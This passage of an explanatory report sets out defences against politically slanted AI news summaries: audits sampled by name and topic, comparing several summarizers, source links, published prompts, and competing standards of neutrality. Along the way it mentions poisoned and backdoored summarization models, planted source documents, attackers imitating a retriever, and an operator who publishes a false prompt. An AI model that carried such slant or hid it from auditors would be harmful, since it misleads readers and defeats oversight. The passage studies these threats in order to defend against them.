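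Sampling by name is much more efficient. Among 20 neutral stories about a politician, three or more slanted summaries would occur by chance only 1.4% of the time. If the attack worked on a quarter of the stories, the auditor would still find at least three about 91% of the time. For a list of 100 names, a threshold of three would cause one or two false alarms on average. Raising the threshold to four would nearly eliminate false alarms, but the chance of catching that attack would fall to 77%.

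The auditor also needs separate baselines for different topics. The browsers moved 14% of neutral articles about gender and diversity programmes to the left without any known attack, so a sample of 100 such articles would almost always reach the limit of seven. The auditor also needs to count left and right shifts separately. At the combined rate of about 5.3%, seven or more slanted summaries would occur by chance 28% of the time.

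An audit should therefore combine a random sample of summaries with samples about prominent names and topics, and compare each sample with the digest's earlier record. The same judge has to rate the old and new summaries, because a stricter judge would make an unchanged digest look worse. Xia and colleagues also recommend repeated audits, since companies keep changing these products.

The auditor has to check the balance of content as well as tone. In one example from *When Bigger Isn't Better*, the sources contained equal amounts of left, centre and right material about the jailing of Paul Manafort, Trump's former campaign chairman. The summary's language was more neutral, so it would have scored better than the sources on a test for loaded language, but the left's share of the content fell from a third to 11%.

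### Comparing several summarizers

An operator or reader can also give the same article to several summarizers and look for a summary that differs from the others. In the browser audit, this comparison showed that Edge toned down right-leaning articles far more often than Chrome and Comet did. The method works best when an attacker has corrupted only one of the systems.

Using several systems works poorly when they share a slant, and language models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. The more accurate models agreed on their mistakes even more often, including models from different companies. In forecasting, *The Oracle's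 Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions.

A majority vote may not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct answer was often outvoted.

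None of these studies measured political slant, but they suggest that agreement among chatbots is weak evidence of neutrality. If most summarizers lean left on gender issues, one that doesn't will look faulty. Comparing summarizers also fails when the slant comes from the sources, because every summarizer that reads the same planted pages may repeat it.

In *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization*, Xie and Ni (2026) had models from two companies check each claim in a news summary against the article, Wikipedia and the web. A third company's model then corrected unsupported claims with as few changes as possible, partly because heavy rewriting could change a report's framing. This improved factual consistency but, like other fact-checking, would not catch slant in accurate summaries.

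### Links to the source sentences

Links from a summary to its source let readers check the summary themselves. *Traceable Text* (2024) tested an interface that connects each phrase of a summary to the passage it came from. Readers answered questions about the text faster and more accurately with the links, especially when the summary contained made-up claims.

Ordinary citations help less. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) points out that the citations in ChatGPT and NotebookLM open a source but don't show which parts of the answer are doubtful. *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (2026) adds that checking tools mostly help readers find factual errors, not judge how a supported claim relates to its source. For example, the phrase "forced through" might link to a sentence reporting a 5–4 vote, and the reader would have to notice that the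 sentence doesn't justify the phrase.

An omission is even harder to spot, because the summary contains no phrase to link to the article. A reader who starts from the article can see which passages have no links, and some readers in the *Traceable Text* study read the source first.

Few readers are likely to click through to the sources. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* used browsing data shared by 900 US adults. According to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*, people clicked an ordinary result in 8% of searches that showed an AI summary and 15% of those that didn't. They clicked a link inside the summary about 1% of the time.

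Links can also create unearned trust. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations raised trust even when they were random, while people who checked them trusted the answers less. A partisan digest could therefore gain credibility by adding links that hardly anyone opens. Links may mainly benefit journalists and auditors, who can check many summaries and publish what they find.

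### Publishing the sources and the prompt

A digest can list the articles behind each summary and publish the instructions its model receives. The list lets outsiders see whether one side supplied most of the material, as long as it also shows who owns or funds each site.

Publishing a prompt lets outsiders separate its effect from the model's. On its website, Anthropic publishes the instructions on political even-handedness that it gives Claude, and Phan and colleagues ran their benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 with and without them. The instructions raised sentiment consistency from 39.3% to 50.8% but lowered helpfulness consistency from 64.3% to 52.4%, so the average barely changed.

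A dishonest operator could publish one prompt and use another. If the operator also names the model and sources, an auditor can check for this by regenerating the summaries several times and comparing them with the published ones. Even a perfect match would not rule out a poisoned model, since the auditor's copy would have the same slant.

Disclosure can also help attackers. In the FlippedRAG experiments, the attackers used the system's retrieved passages to imitate its retriever. A digest that shows its sources reveals some of the same information. For a public news service, showing sources is probably worth the risk, because hiding them would also prevent readers from noticing planted ones.

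### What each defence requires

| Defence | What the defender must know or control | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning steps or self-correction | The prompt | A dishonest operator won't use them |
| Approved list of sources | The sources | An approved outlet can be partisan |
| Converting look-alike letters | The text before the model reads it | Ordinary one-sided writing |
| AdvSumm, preference training or consistency training | The weights and trustworthy training examples | Nobody has shown that they stop planted documents or backdoors in summaries |
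| CROW | The weights | Failed against the strongest chat poisoning tested |
| CleanGen | The model's word probabilities and a trusted second model | Slant that both models share |
| Name-insertion detector | A list of suspect names | Triggers missing from the list |
| Random audit | Articles and summaries | Attacks on rare names or topics |
| Audit by name and topic | Articles, summaries and a list | Names and topics missing from the list |
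| Comparison of summarizers | Access to several systems | Shared slant and shared sources |

A publisher that runs its own digest can use most of these defences. If it rents the model, it usually has no access to the weights, but it can still control the prompt and sources and audit the results. When someone makes slanted summaries elsewhere and shares them on a social media platform, the platform has only the posts to examine, so it can at most compare them with the original articles. A reader can do the same for a few stories, or try a second summarizer.

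An operator can guard against outsiders by controlling the prompt and the sources, but readers also need protection from the operator. Someone outside the company therefore has to conduct the audit and choose which politicians' names to test, because the operator could leave out a politician it favours.

### Who decides what is neutral?

All of these checks need a standard of neutrality, and whoever sets the standard can build a slant into it. In consistency training, the midpoint depends on the left- and right-leaning example answers. Someone who paired a mild left-leaning example with an extreme right-leaning one would move the midpoint to the right, and the training would reward right-leaning answers as balanced. Phan and colleagues recognised this problem and compared four models as sources of examples. GPT-5.5's left and right versions were only faintly slanted or indistinguishable in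 55% of cases, compared with about 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which they chose.

Governments can also try to set the standard for neutrality. In July 2025, the White House required "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors. Companies have since tuned their models to neutrality tests, including some they wrote themselves. A government that could define neutrality for every digest would have more influence over political summaries than any attacker described so far.

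*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that no standard can be completely neutral, because even a moderate position is political. It recommends approximating neutrality in ways that suit the situation. A digest might attribute opinions in one case and present several views in another.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, propose letting the opposing sides judge. They first discard any answer if another would please one side more without pleasing the other less. Among the rest, they choose the one with the smallest gap in approval:

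gap = |approval of side 1 − approval of side 2|

Suppose Democrats and Republicans rate three summaries of the Marlow vote from 0 to 1. The first gets 0.8 from Democrats and 0.4 from Republicans, the second gets 0.66 and 0.64, and the third, which is evasive, gets 0.4 from both. The second summary wins. The evasive one has no gap between its ratings, but both parties rate the second one higher.

In a study of 20 US issues, 7,434 people rated AI answers without knowing which model had written them. Answers that gave each side a short paragraph were most often the neutral choice. On average, the two sides' approval of these answers differed by less than 5%, and it was less than 10% below their approval of answers that took their own side. So readers who disagree about abortion or gun control can largely agree on what a fair answer looks like.

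This makes it harder for one company or party to control the definition, but someone still has to choose the groups. If only Democrats and Republicans rate the Marlow summaries, residents who mainly care about the road cut have no say. The participants also rated answers to questions rather than summaries shown beside their source articles. Both parties might approve of a summary that left out a fact embarrassing to both.
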